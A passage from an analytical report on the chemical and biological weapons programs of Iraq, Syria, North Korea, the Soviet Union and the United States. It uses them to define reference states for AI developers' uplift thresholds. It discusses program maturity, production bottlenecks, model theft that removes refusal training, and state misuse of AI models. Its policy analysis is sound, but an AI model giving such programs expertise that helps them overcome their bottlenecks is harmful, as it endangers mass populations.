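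The intelligence service also had a separate team that developed poisons for assassination and tested them on people, some of whom died. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence linking these tests to the military program. Because the tests had a different aim, they should not count in judging how close Iraq was to a biological weapon for war.

### The rush of 1990

Until early 1990, the military program advanced in fairly orderly steps. After Saddam's speech in April, which identified Israel as a threat, Hussein Kamel ordered the program to produce weapons as quickly as possible. The pressure grew again in August, when Iraq invaded Kuwait. The program took over two civilian facilities, including a vaccine plant, and increased its output.

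The scientists had almost no time to design a biological weapon. Hussein Kamel picked a bomb and a missile warhead that the chemical program already used, and the scientists did not get to discuss alternatives. The virus researchers had even less time. Their leader joined in July 1990 and had achieved very little when the war started six months later.

In January 1991, by its own account, Iraq had 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with biological agents. It had hidden them at five sites, and Saddam had authorized their use against Israel, Saudi Arabia and American forces under certain conditions. Iraq never used them. The program took about five years to go from a small research group to filled weapons, or about 16 years counting from the institute's founding in 1974.

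The Iraq Survey Group thought that Iraq's weapons were "suboptimal" and came from an immature development program, though it made no such criticism of agent production. It believed the weapons could have been effective in certain circumstances. UNMOVIC judged that the bombs could not spread a biological agent efficiently, and noted that Iraq had deployed nothing designed to do so.

The general who commanded Iraq's missile forces said that a warhead would have done its job if enough of the agent survived the impact for the enemy to detect it. That standard makes sense for a weapon meant to cause terror, but it is very low for one meant to cause mass casualties. The likely toll is a matter of judgment because Iraq never used these warheads in war.

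The inspectors had earlier underestimated Iraq. When they first visited Al Hakam in 1991, some features made them suspicious, but the site's safety precautions looked too poor for work with dangerous organisms. They later learned that the Iraqis had accepted some risk of contamination.

### What slowed the two programs down

Bad management is the best-documented cause of delay. The 1978 investigation established that the institute had failed, partly because of fraud. The institute's closure set the biological program back much further than the chemical program, which restarted on a large scale three years later. The biological group did not form until 1985.

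The longer wait for biological weapons probably reflected Iraq's priorities more than its ability. Chemical weapons offered quick results in the war with Iran, which Iraq was in danger of losing. Mahmud Bilal, a former senior weapons scientist, told the Iraq Survey Group that the success of chemical weapons in that war had helped revive interest in biological weapons. This is plausible, but it is one participant's explanation, given many years later.

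The evidence for shortages of materials and equipment is also good, because UNMOVIC found records of Iraq's purchases and Iraq admitted that foreign export controls had hurt it. Governments began requiring licenses for sales of important chemicals in 1984, after a UN mission confirmed that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq War. Iraq's program ran short of chemicals and equipment in the late 1980s. It turned to brokers and false paperwork, which raised its costs, and started projects to make its own raw materials. The Gulf War interrupted several of these projects.

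Yet the shortages are hard to see in the production figures. Declared output more than tripled between 1984 and 1987, when it reached 1,110 tons. It fell to 890 tons in 1988, but Iraq stopped production when the war ended in August, so the monthly rate was higher than in 1987. The controls may have kept output below what Iraq wanted, but they did not stop it from growing.

Export controls affected the biological program more directly. In 1988, foreign suppliers could not get licenses to sell the main production equipment for the Al Hakam factory, so Iraq took equipment from a veterinary vaccine laboratory and another civilian plant. The factory was not finished until that December and began production early the next year, so the refusal seems to have limited its capacity more than it delayed its opening.

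In another case, the scientists spent time trying to buy a machine abroad, although the Iraq Survey Group believed one they already had would have worked after some safety changes. A delay that looks like the result of an equipment shortage may therefore have been partly due to poor judgment.

The time Iraq lost through missing expertise is much harder to establish. Its chemists mostly copied known foreign methods. They learned the basics from courses abroad, publications, patents and conferences, then had to work out in the laboratory what the published sources left out. This must have taken time, but the available accounts do not separate this delay from those caused by fraud and unfinished plants in the 1970s. The impurities in the nerve agents are also ambiguous evidence of missing expertise. UNMOVIC treats them as a technical barrier that Iraq could not overcome, which suggests a lack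 of skill, but the program was also taking every shortcut it could to supply an army at war.

In biology, al-Hindawi was one of the few Iraqis who understood large-scale production with micro-organisms, and the virus work had no leader until the last months. This apparent shortage of expertise may be another sign of low priority, because a government that had wanted biological weapons earlier could have trained or hired these people earlier, as Iraq did for its other weapons programs.

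The evidence is weakest for secrecy as a cause of delay. The biological program was the most secret of Iraq's unconventional weapons programs, so the slow learning that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes should be easiest to find there. However, its scientists were not isolated, because the chemical program gave them laboratories, munitions and help with testing a toxin. Iraq also built the Al Hakam factory in about nine months without foreign help. Secrecy saved the factory from attack in 1991, when the coalition bombed a baby milk plant that it mistakenly believed made biological weapons. Secrecy may still have slowed learning in Iraq, but that is an inference from how covert programs generally work.

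### Which Iraq?

Iraq's chemical and biological programs began at the same level on the four-stage scale but were at different levels by the late 1980s. These placements are judgments based on the inspectors' findings.

| Date | Chemical program | Biological program |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Stage 1: laboratory work, with plants under construction | Stage 1: research with poor results |
| End of 1988 | Stage 3: large output and weapons used in war | Stage 1: small-scale output, with the main factory just finished |
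| January 1991 | Stage 3: large stocks, experienced staff and work on new agents | Stage 2: bulk production, with filled weapons of doubtful value |

Iraq's chemical program was mature whether or not it had reached stage 4. It had operated for almost a decade and was developing new agents, but it still depended on foreign suppliers for most of its raw chemicals and had not yet learned to make nerve agents that stayed stable in storage. These basic problems suggest that it belongs at an earlier stage.

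The biological program is harder to place. It had filled weapons and a leader prepared to use them, which is an argument for stage 3. But stage 3 requires confidence in the weapons, and neither the inspectors nor Iraq's own missile commander had that confidence. The Iraq Survey Group also wrote that Iraq hoped to resume its progress toward a mature biological program after 1991, which implies that it did not have one yet.

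"Pre-1991 Iraq" could therefore mean either of two reference states. Iraq's chemical program was established and could make about 1,000 tons of agent in a year. Iraq had used chemical weapons in dozens of battles, though the program still had trouble with quality and supplies. The biological program was young, with a budget of tens of millions of dollars, a recent PhD in charge and no reliable weapon. It roughly resembles the team in Anthropic's current definition of CB-2, except that Iraq worked with known agents rather than novel ones.

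Iraq's biological program is an imperfect model of a nascent one because Iraq could use munitions, laboratories and testing experience from its mature chemical program. A state starting with biology alone would have none of these, so it would probably need more than Iraq's five years to get as far.

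## Syria's chemical weapons program

Egypt supplied Syria's first chemical weapons shortly before the two countries attacked Israel in October 1973, and Syria developed its own production in the 1980s. By 2013 it had a large stockpile, which it agreed to give up after a nerve agent attack near Damascus. A threshold that named "Syria" as its reference state could therefore mean a beginner, an established producer or a country trying to restart its program.

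There is much less evidence about the early decades of Syria's program than about Iraq's. International inspectors first reached the program in 2013, and the government of Bashar al-Assad then withheld information from them for eleven years. Most public accounts of the 1970s and 1980s come from Western intelligence agencies, exiles and journalists, so the dates for that period are estimates.

### A research center with two purposes

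The program's main institution was the Scientific Studies and Research Center (SSRC), which the government set up in 1969 as an apparently civilian agency. The Washington Institute's *Syria Chemical Weapons Program Helped By Western Companies Selling Precursor Nerve Agents* cites analyst Dany Shoham's view that the center was a front for a secret chemical program it ran with the military. According to a news report in the Jewish Journal, its civilian head was a figurehead and military intelligence was in charge. The report also quotes a description of the center as better equipped than any of Syria's four universities. This gave the program a large share of the country's limited scientific resources.

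According to the Wisconsin Project's *Syria Chemical Weapon Update* (1997), the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency dated the start of the program to the early 1970s, while the CIA thought Syria had launched its own program only in the mid-1980s. The agencies may have been dating different events, since in the early 1970s Syria decided to acquire chemical weapons and obtained some from Egypt but did not yet make them.

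NTI's *Syria Chemical Overview* reports that Syria also bought protective equipment abroad in the 1970s and 1980s, including Soviet vehicles with chemical protection and more than 11,000 Chinese masks. These purchases are weak evidence that Syria planned to attack with chemical weapons, because an army that expected only to defend against them would need the same equipment.

### Foreign training and supplies

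Western military experts told Reuters that Syria lacked the technology and scientific capacity to build the program alone, and that it relied on neighbors, allies and European chemical dealers (*Syria's chemical weapons programme was built to counter Israel*, 2013).

Part of this help was training. Exiled scientists who had worked on the program told Mediapart, for *How Assad regime built chemical arsenal*, that Syria sent young colleagues to West Germany to learn how to run chemical plants. A young engineer can learn the chemistry from books, but running a plant is largely tacit knowledge, so it is the kind of skill a government would pay to send people abroad to learn. The scientists also said that Syria decided in the 1980s to produce sarin, a nerve agent.

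In 1989, CIA director William Webster said that Syria could not have made chemical weapons without the chemicals and equipment it got from West European firms. His statement does not establish that these supplies were enough. Syria seems to have been short of skills and materials at the same time, and the public evidence does not show which shortage delayed the program more.

How long Syria took to reach production depends on the starting date. The Washington Institute places the SSRC's first steps toward chemical munitions in the early 1980s, and the Defense Intelligence Agency reported in 1990 that Syria had developed sarin for use in weapons, which gives less than ten years. Counting from the early 1970s gives ten to twenty years. Iraq's chemical program was much faster after its relaunch in 1981, but Iraq was at war and already had a laboratory and trained chemists.

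Amy Smithson, a weapons researcher, said in The Forward's *Syria Built Chemical Arsenal to Counter Israel* that the program relied heavily on outside help at first but that Syria was by then thought able to produce chemical weapons domestically. Carnegie Endowment (2003) called the program "extensive and advanced" ten years before Syria declared it. At the time, American intelligence agencies believed Syria had a significant stock of sarin and was working on VX.

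### The stockpile Syria declared

On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* gives death toll estimates ranging from 1,144 to 1,466. The United States threatened airstrikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to disarm. On September 14, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. It had to declare its entire program to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty.

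Syria declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals, 27 production facilities and some unfilled munitions. The tonnage is slightly more than Iraq produced in its peak year, but the two figures are not directly comparable because most of Syria's total was ingredients rather than finished agent.

*Lessons learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp, 2015), a review for the OPCW's director-general, describes how other countries removed Syria's chemicals during a civil war. Danish and Norwegian cargo ships had taken the declared materials out of the country by August 2014. The United States destroyed the mustard agent and a key nerve agent ingredient aboard a ship, and plants in Britain, Finland and the United States dealt with the rest. Inspectors eventually confirmed the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

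If the declaration had been complete, Syria would have had almost nothing left except its people and their experience. The OPCW doubted early on that it was complete, and sent experts to check it in April 2014. Over the following years, the OPCW raised 26 issues with the declaration, some of which concerned large quantities of agent and munitions that Syria might never have declared.

### What the attacks show about capability

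International investigators confirmed many chemical attacks during the civil war. The table lists four of the best known.

| Attack | Chemical | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, August 2013 | Sarin | A UN mission confirmed the agent in 2013 but had no mandate to name the attacker |
| Ltamenah, March 2017 (three attacks) | Sarin twice, chlorine once | The OPCW's investigation team held the Syrian air force responsible in April 2020 |
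| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Sarin | A joint OPCW and UN investigation held the Syrian government responsible in October 2017 |
| Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | The OPCW's investigation team held the Syrian air force responsible in January 2023 |

The chlorine attacks reveal very little about the weapons program. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical that cities use to treat drinking water, and a state with no weapons scientists or laboratories could have obtained it and carried out crude attacks. Chemical attacks do not always require a state, either. The Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) notes that the OPCW also found that the Islamic State group had used chemical weapons in the war.

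Sarin is much stronger evidence, since Syria had to make it, or at least its ingredients, and put it into munitions designed for it. The 2017 attacks came almost three years after the declared chemicals left the country, so Syria had either hidden part of its old stock or made more. In July 2020, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah. Syria missed the deadline, and in 2021 the OPCW's member states suspended its voting rights.

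Deaths are a poor measure of a program's maturity because a state may kill people with chlorine while its nerve agent program is still in the laboratory, and a state with a mature program may never use its large stocks. Anyone who chose Syria as a reference because of its attacks would need to specify which ones, or risk including attacks that required hardly any expertise.

### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

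Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW's director-general visited Damascus in February 2025 to end what the organization called "11 years of obstruction" (Global Issues, *Syria*, 2025). Inspectors began working with the new authorities in March. During a visit in April, they met the new head of the SSRC, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025).

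The program was much more widespread than Syria had declared. In the OPCW's monthly report from May 2026, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, the director-general wrote that more than 100 locations may have been involved in addition to the 26 Syria had declared. Inspectors had by then visited just over 20 of the additional locations and thought at least four might be sites Syria should have declared. They also found chemical warfare agents in samples from buried barrels. The director-general also reported that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo and that the Syrian army was investigating.

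The most important discovery came that same month, when inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in the center and north of the country. Arab 48's *سورية* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, says Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs like those used at Ltamenah and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those used at Ghouta. The mission said searches had also turned up sarin ingredients and mixing equipment. Russia objected to how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame for the find, according to UN News' *Syria*, while France thought the find had only begun to show how much Assad had hidden.

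Syria amended its declaration in June, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, and empty munitions. In September, the United Nations disarmament chief told the Security Council that the OPCW had restored Syria's rights in July and that its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of 42 bombs in August, the first such destruction since 2014 (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). The bombs were empty, so their destruction is better evidence of Syria's cooperation than of how much agent remained.

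The work was still unfinished in late November. Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, a report by Syria's state news agency, describes a speech by the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior. She said that inspectors had identified more equipment early that month, apparently for making or using chemical weapons, and that the OPCW and Syria had agreed to work faster. She aimed to eventually treat Syria like any other member. In May, the OPCW still could not regard Syria's declaration as accurate and complete, and 19 of the 26 issues remained open.

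These findings will probably change the accepted history of the program. The OPCW announced in March that it was reassessing the program's full extent (OPCW, 2026), and the new authorities have handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. The documents may contain details that outsiders have for Iraq's program but not for Syria's, such as output by year.

### When Syria's program was nascent

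On the four-stage scale, "nascent" fits Syria for perhaps fifteen years. The later placements are more certain than the earlier ones.

| Date | Stage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 1 at most | Syria had Egyptian weapons but no production of its own |
| Around 1990 | 2, possibly 3 | It had developed sarin for use in weapons, but how reliably it could produce the agent is uncertain |
| 2013 | At least 3 | It had large stocks, its own experts and weapons it had used |
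| 2014 to 2024 | Uncertain | It had lost its declared stocks and plants but kept hidden munitions, and used sarin in 2017 |

The first row doesn't fit the scale well, because the scale assumes that a state learns to make an agent before it has a weapon. Syria had usable weapons in 1973, but it had received them from someone else. Its program was still nascent because it could not have replaced them, yet a simple check for "usable weapons" would have placed it two stages too high. Anyone describing a reference state should therefore say whether it made its weapons or received them.

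By 2013 Syria's chemical weapons program was mature. Syria had worked on chemical weapons for about four decades, had probably produced them for more than two, and had just killed over a thousand people in a single attack. It may still have depended partly on foreign suppliers, which would count against placing the program in stage 4 but not against calling it mature. A threshold that used "Syria" to mean a small, struggling program would have to refer to the 1970s or early 1980s, the period with the poorest evidence.

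### Rebuilding is different from starting

A *rebuilding program* is one that a government restarts after disarmament, having lost its weapons, plants and suppliers but kept part of its expertise. Such a program is neither nascent nor mature in the usual way. It cannot produce anything, so it would be at stage 1, but some of its scientists have been through the whole process before. They know which approaches failed, what a working plant needs and how long each step takes.

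Syria can help readers imagine such a program, but it isn't an example of one. The new government is helping to destroy what remains. The Assad government never fully disarmed, and nobody has shown publicly whether the sarin it used in 2017 was new or left over. Iraq's chemical program is a better historical case, though on a small scale, because it restarted in 1981 with scientists from an institute that had closed three years earlier.

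The distinction matters because an AI model that supplies expertise helps a rebuilding program less than a first attempt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a first attempt needs six years to acquire expertise and four to acquire plants and supplies. A rebuilding program needs only one year to refresh its expertise but five for plants and supplies, because inspectors know its old sites and foreign sellers are wary. If a model halves the time needed for expertise and changes nothing else, it shortens that step by three years for the first attempt and by six months for the rebuilding program.

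| | First attempt | Rebuilding program |
|---|---|---|
| One task after the other, without the model | 10 years | 6 years |
| One task after the other, with the model | 7 years | 5.5 years |
| Both tasks at once, without the model | 6 years | 5 years |
| Both tasks at once, with the model | 4 years | 5 years |

The model saves the first attempt two or three years. It saves the rebuilding program at most six months, and no time if the two tasks run at the same time, because the plants take five years anyway. The result would be different if the model could also help with buying equipment or designing plants, which are a rebuilding program's largest tasks.

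Expertise also decays, so the one-year figure holds only for a government that restarts soon. Some of the SSRC's former experts are already in exile, and others are among the 18 people the new authorities have detained in connection with the program. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right about shared team knowledge, reassembling half of an old team would recover less than half of what it knew. The archives would help, but her Soviet example suggests that documents cannot replace the missing people. After thirty years, a rebuilding program might be little more than a first attempt with good records. A model could then be quite valuable, because it might help new scientists understand the old files.

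Developers' definitions differ greatly in how they treat a program that is rebuilding after disarmament. The main text of Anthropic's CBRN-4 refers to state programs with expert teams, which fits a recently disarmed state rather well. The current CB-2 would not count a state that still had its specialists, and its harm clause probably excludes chemical weapons anyway. A developer that used a rebuilding program as the reference would need to state how long ago production stopped and how many of the people who ran it are still available.

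## North Korea's chemical and biological programs

No inspector has ever examined chemical or biological weapons work in North Korea, whose government denies doing any. By contrast, outsiders learned most of what they know about Iraq's programs from inspectors, and inspectors are now uncovering Syria's. Foreign governments that follow the subject generally believe North Korea has a large chemical arsenal, but they know much less about its biological program. Their public statements about that program are consistent with anything from a few military laboratories to a stock of usable weapons, so outsiders can't say with confidence how much an AI model would help it.

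### The chemical stockpile and the killing of Kim Jong Nam

The usual figure for North Korea's chemical weapons stockpile is 2,500 to 5,000 tons, which South Korea's defense ministry estimated in its 2022 white paper, published in February 2023. The ministry also estimated that North Korea had been making chemical weapons since the 1980s. By comparison, Syria declared about 1,300 tons in 2013, most of it ingredients, and Iraq declared that it had produced about 3,900 tons of agent in ten years.

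The ministry has published the same range for more than a decade. The stock may have stayed the same size, or the ministry may have had little new information. The range also does not distinguish between agents or show how old the stock is, and Iraq's trouble with storage suggests that some of what North Korea made in the 1980s could have decayed by now. But if the estimate is roughly right, the chemical program is mature, because North Korea must have had working plants and experienced staff to make thousands of tons, even if half of that is now useless.

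The best-known evidence of North Korea's chemical program is the murder of Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un. On February 13, 2017, two women wiped the nerve agent VX on his face at Kuala Lumpur's airport, and he died on the way to the hospital. Malaysian investigators identified the agent, and in 2018 the United States formally held the North Korean government responsible. North Korea has denied involvement.

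Killing one man takes a tiny quantity of VX, which a good laboratory could make. The attack is therefore evidence of skilled chemists, but not of factories or weapons that an army could use. That makes it a poor guide to the program's maturity, as were Syria's chlorine attacks, which required little skill.

American intelligence agencies wrote in their March 2026 threat assessment, excerpted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation* (2026), that North Korea maintains its chemical weapons capabilities and might use them in a war or a clandestine attack. Stage 3 is a reasonable placement for the chemical program, although it depends heavily on one government's tonnage estimate.

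### What American officials claim about biology

In its April 2025 annual report on other countries' compliance with arms control treaties, the U.S. State Department (2025) concluded that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" biological weapons program and is violating the Biological Weapons Convention, which it joined in 1987. The department believes that North Korea has had some capability since at least the 1960s and can produce bacteria, viruses and toxins for military purposes.

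The department defines a biological warfare program broadly, as any effort approved by a country's leaders to acquire, develop, produce or keep biological agents for possible use as weapons. Research alone can be enough. Iraq's failed institute of the 1970s would probably have qualified, so the finding fits any of the four stages of maturity.

The department wrote that North Korea "probably is capable" of turning agents into weapons, and its examples were small devices for covert attacks, not bombs or missiles. It did not claim that North Korea possesses filled weapons or a stockpile of agents. In the same document, it described Russia's program in much stronger terms, as highly capable and able to produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military objectives.

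The department also stated that North Korea can genetically engineer "biological products with technologies such as CRISPR", a gene-editing tool. It attributed this to unnamed sources and to North Korea's State Academy of Sciences, which belongs to a government with an interest in advertising its science. Laboratories worldwide use CRISPR for medicine and agriculture, so the statement is evidence of modern training and equipment rather than of weapons work. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the weapons program included "genetically engineered agents", which the department had not claimed.

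The intelligence agencies went slightly further in March 2026, judging that North Korea, like China and Russia, probably still knows how to make traditional biological agents and is able to "employ" them. They also believed it was still seeking agents of highly infectious or contagious diseases. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), the director of national intelligence told senators that North Korea was working to "maintain" its biological and chemical capabilities, which implies that it already has some.

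A capability to "employ" pathogens would normally mean a usable weapon of some kind. But the agencies also wrote that most states with chemical or biological programs developed their weapons for tactical purposes such as targeted killings. North Korea might be able to carry out an assassination with a biological weapon but not an attack on an army or a city, in which case its program would be nascent for a threshold about mass casualties.

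### Why the evidence is thin

Some specialists think popular accounts of the biological program go beyond the evidence. Elisa Harris, who worked on arms control in the Clinton White House, argued in a 2020 study for 38 North, a website about North Korea, that the public record did not support the more confident claims of an advanced program. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticizes an earlier State Department compliance report more generally for offering little evidence for its accusations. Neither criticism shows that the program is weak. The department notes that it may provide more information at a higher level of classification, so its classified evidence could be stronger than what it has made public.

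Outsiders have no right to inspect North Korea's chemical and biological programs, because the country never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. Members of the biological convention are supposed to exchange information every year, but North Korea last did so in 1990, when it said it had nothing relevant to report. In July 2025, American, Japanese and South Korean experts met to discuss both programs. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Northeast Asia Biological Chemical and Security Roundtable* (2025), they agreed that newer technologies such as synthetic biology "may be pursued" by North Korea in the near term. They did not present new evidence that such work had begun.

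Even monitoring sanctions has become harder. A Russian veto in March 2024 ended the UN panel of experts that investigated violations. Eleven governments set up a replacement outside the UN that October, but its latest report, summarized in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026), covers North Korean workers abroad rather than weapons laboratories.

Defectors provide some of the missing information, but few worked on secret weapons, and those who did usually knew only their own part of the program and may have left it years ago. Physical evidence can be ambiguous as well. In 2017, South Korean television reported that a soldier who had defected had antibodies against anthrax. He could have been vaccinated, but an army might vaccinate its soldiers because it planned an attack or because it feared one. He might also have caught the disease from livestock.

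A plant's purpose is just as hard to determine. In June 2015, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un touring the Pyongyang Bio-technical Institute, which officially makes biological pesticides. Melissa Hanham, a researcher who studied the photographs, argued that the plant could produce anthrax on a military scale. Photographs can show what equipment a plant has, but not what it makes or whether its staff could reliably make something else. Even a visit may not be enough to tell, as UN inspectors found at Iraq's Al Hakam factory.

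The wording of the State Department's compliance reports has also changed over the years. The Arms Control Association described the 2005 edition, and NK News (2014) described the 2014 edition. *New Language in the 2019 report* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2019) compared the 2018 and 2019 editions. NDTV quoted the 2024 text, which is nearly identical to the 2025 text.

| Edition | What it contained about North Korea's biological program |
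|---|---|
| 2005 | North Korea was one of six countries possessing or pursuing biological arms |
| 2014 | North Korea might still be willing to use biological weapons |
| 2018 | Nothing, because the biological section covered only Russia |
| 2024 and 2025 | North Korea had a dedicated, national-level offensive program |

According to NK News's paraphrase of another edition, the program had "likely developed" agents for military campaigns. The department dates the capability to the 1960s, so the program may have grown much less than the changes in wording suggest. The gap in 2018 looks like a change of format, since the department added profiles of other countries the next year. The public versions do not make clear whether the firmer language since then reflects new intelligence or only new drafting.

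### Sanctions, money and hackers

North Korea's isolation should make expert advice from an AI model more valuable, because the country has far fewer opportunities than Iraq or Syria had to train scientists abroad or hire foreign companies. In November 2016, the UN Security Council extended a ban on specialized training for North Koreans to subjects including advanced chemical engineering, and told member states to suspend most scientific cooperation with the country. The Council exempted medical exchanges, so biologists may be less cut off than chemists.

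North Korea is far from completely isolated. The State Department believes that it is still improving its biological capabilities by working with other countries on dual-use science and by buying equipment and materials. For its missile program, North Korea illicitly buys what it cannot make itself, often with the help of Chinese and Russian nationals, according to an American intelligence agency cited in The Morung Express' *North Korea in 'strongest strategic position' in decades*. Sanctions probably cause delays and raise prices, as export controls did for Iraq, but they have not stopped North Korea from getting supplies.

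Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. According to Gabbard, North Korea probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. The eleven governments estimate that its workers abroad earned another $450 million to $800 million that year. A small share of one year's thefts would pay for a biological program as large as Iraq's. But North Korea spends much of this money on nuclear weapons and missiles, and a small biological program may reflect those priorities.

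The state hacking program behind the thefts also spies. In the threat assessment excerpted by the National Institute for Public Policy, the intelligence agencies wrote that North Korea uses cyber espionage "to fill gaps in the regime's weapons programs". North Korea also places information technology workers with false credentials in foreign companies and increasingly uses such insiders to get around security measures.

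These skills affect an AI threshold in two ways. Hackers can already steal unpublished research and technical documents, which raises the baseline and slightly reduces what a model can add. They might also steal the model itself. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can block suspicious users, but a thief with a copy could remove that training, and the developer could not block them. For a state like North Korea, a developer's security against theft may therefore matter more than its restrictions on what the model will tell users.

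North Koreans have also used foreign AI models without stealing them. OpenAI and Microsoft reported in February 2024 that a North Korean hacking group had used OpenAI's models to research experts on the country, write simple code and draft deceptive messages. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies. People working for the government can therefore reach American models despite sanctions, but these cases involve hacking and fraud, not weapons science. In its 2025 compliance report, the State Department judged that China could probably use public AI tools for work relevant to biological weapons, but it made no such statement about North Korea.

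### The same model in a weak program and an armed one

How much would North Korea's biological program benefit from a model that could discuss experiments as well as a good specialist, suggest why one failed and help plan the next? The model could not provide equipment, materials or hands-on laboratory practice.

If the program is weak, it has trained biologists and some modern laboratories, but nobody who has reliably made a biological agent in quantity. Its scientists repeat mistakes that an experienced colleague would recognize, and sanctions make it hard to hire one from abroad. The model could fill part of that role, so the program has a great deal to gain. It might avoid years of trial and error and move from organized research toward reliable production. The scientists might still fail, because they may lack equipment or be unable to tell good advice from bad, as Ouagrham-Gormley warns.

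If the program already has usable weapons, its staff solved most of these problems long ago, perhaps in the 1980s. They know which methods work in their own plants, including things that no published source contains. For those weapons, the model would add little beyond saving them some reading and helping to train new recruits. It might be more useful if they wanted a novel agent, since their experience would then be a poorer guide.

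A developer applying the main text of Anthropic's CBRN-4 would therefore reach different conclusions about the same model and the same country. The model would dramatically lower technical barriers for the weak program, which was one of the policy's examples of substantial uplift, but it probably would not meet the threshold for the armed program. The current CB-2 excludes both cases when the agent is known, but they differ again when the agent is novel.

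A cautious developer should usually assume that North Korea's program is weak, because a weak program has more to learn from a model. Military planners defending South Korea should instead assume that the North has working biological weapons, because underestimating the enemy could be disastrous. Official estimates that lean toward this worst case could therefore lead a developer to underestimate what its model contributes.

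Assuming that a program is weak is cautious only if the threshold measures how much a model changes the program's abilities. A threshold based on expected deaths would need to consider both weak and armed programs. Chan and colleagues' point about absolute gains applies here too, because a small improvement to an armed program might endanger more people than a large improvement to a laboratory that never produces a weapon.

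Naming North Korea as the reference state would also make the threshold unstable. If a defector brought out convincing proof of biological weapons, a model above the threshold could fall below it without any change to the model. A developer could avoid this by describing a program instead of naming a country. The description might be of a state with trained biologists, modern laboratories, capable hackers and little access to foreign specialists, but no reliable production. A developer can test a model against that description without knowing whether it fits North Korea.

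## The Soviet Union and the United States as mature programs

The Soviet and American programs are the clearest examples of mature biological weapons programs. They lasted for decades, employed thousands of people and developed the means to spread biological agents over large areas, which no other country is known to have done. Outsiders can't tell whether North Korea's program is weak or armed, but they have much less doubt about these two. Both had little left to learn about the weapons they already made, though one Soviet plant still needed five years to reproduce a weapon that another Soviet institute had designed.

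### Six decades of Soviet work

The Soviet program began in about 1928, when a secret decree ordered offensive and defensive work. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) divides the program's history into two generations. The first used natural pathogens that had caused epidemics during the First World War and the Russian civil war. The second began in about 1972, when the leadership decided to use genetic engineering to create organisms better suited to war. The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which banned all such weapons.

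The first generation lasted more than forty years but had many setbacks. Stalin's purges of the late 1930s removed the program's founder, Yakov Fishman, and the secret police arrested many microbiologists and put some to work in prison laboratories. The main military institute had to leave the Moscow area after its deputy director unknowingly carried plague into the city, and it moved twice more during the German invasion. Soviet biology also suffered for decades under Trofim Lysenko, a politically powerful agronomist who rejected genetics. Smithson writes in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that his influence damaged the weapons program too.

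Some of the Soviet program's knowledge and equipment came from abroad. At the end of the Second World War, the Red Army captured members of Unit 731, Japan's biological weapons organization, and learned a good deal from them. Later, the trade ministry secretly bought foreign equipment, and the KGB collected material and intelligence. But Smithson thinks the program ran mainly on domestic resources, unlike Iraq's chemical program, which imported nearly all its raw chemicals.

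Smithson puts the second generation of the Soviet program at 40 to 50 facilities with about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians. Roughly 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization founded in 1973 that also made medicines and veterinary products. Another 15,000 worked for the defense ministry, and about 10,000 worked for the agriculture ministry on weapons against crops and livestock. That leaves about 10,000 for all the other institutes involved.

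These numbers come largely from the memoir of Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992. Nobody outside Russia can check them against official records, which are still secret. Zilinskas adds that even Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know about the most important decisions, so the civilian half of the program is much better documented than the military half.

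Information about funding is even scarcer. In 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev approved a five-year plan to spend about $1 billion on new agents and production plants. Spread over 65,000 people, this comes to about $3,000 per person per year, so it was probably an addition to the program's running costs and not the whole budget.

Accounts differ on how well the weapons would have worked. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the program by far the largest and most sophisticated ever undertaken, and Cross and Carus report that it probably developed effective munitions. But in 1992, Russia declared that the program had never achieved anything militarily significant because its methods, equipment and materials were poor. Russian officials had an obvious reason to belittle the program, and defectors had some reason to impress their new hosts.

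British and American experts visited seven of the sites between 1991 and 1994 and saw test chambers and safety features that made little sense for the civilian research the staff described. This is good evidence that the program was offensive, but weaker evidence about how the weapons would have performed in a war, since the Soviet Union only tested them. Cross and Carus also point out that so little is known about Soviet plans for using the weapons that the military may never have had a proper battlefield doctrine.

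### The American program

The United States started its program later, during the Second World War, and expanded it quickly. According to NTI's *United States Biological Overview*, the United States spent more than $40 million on facilities and equipment between 1942 and March 1945, and about 4,000 people were working on the program by the end of the war. It also collaborated with Britain and Canada, so it could learn from their work.

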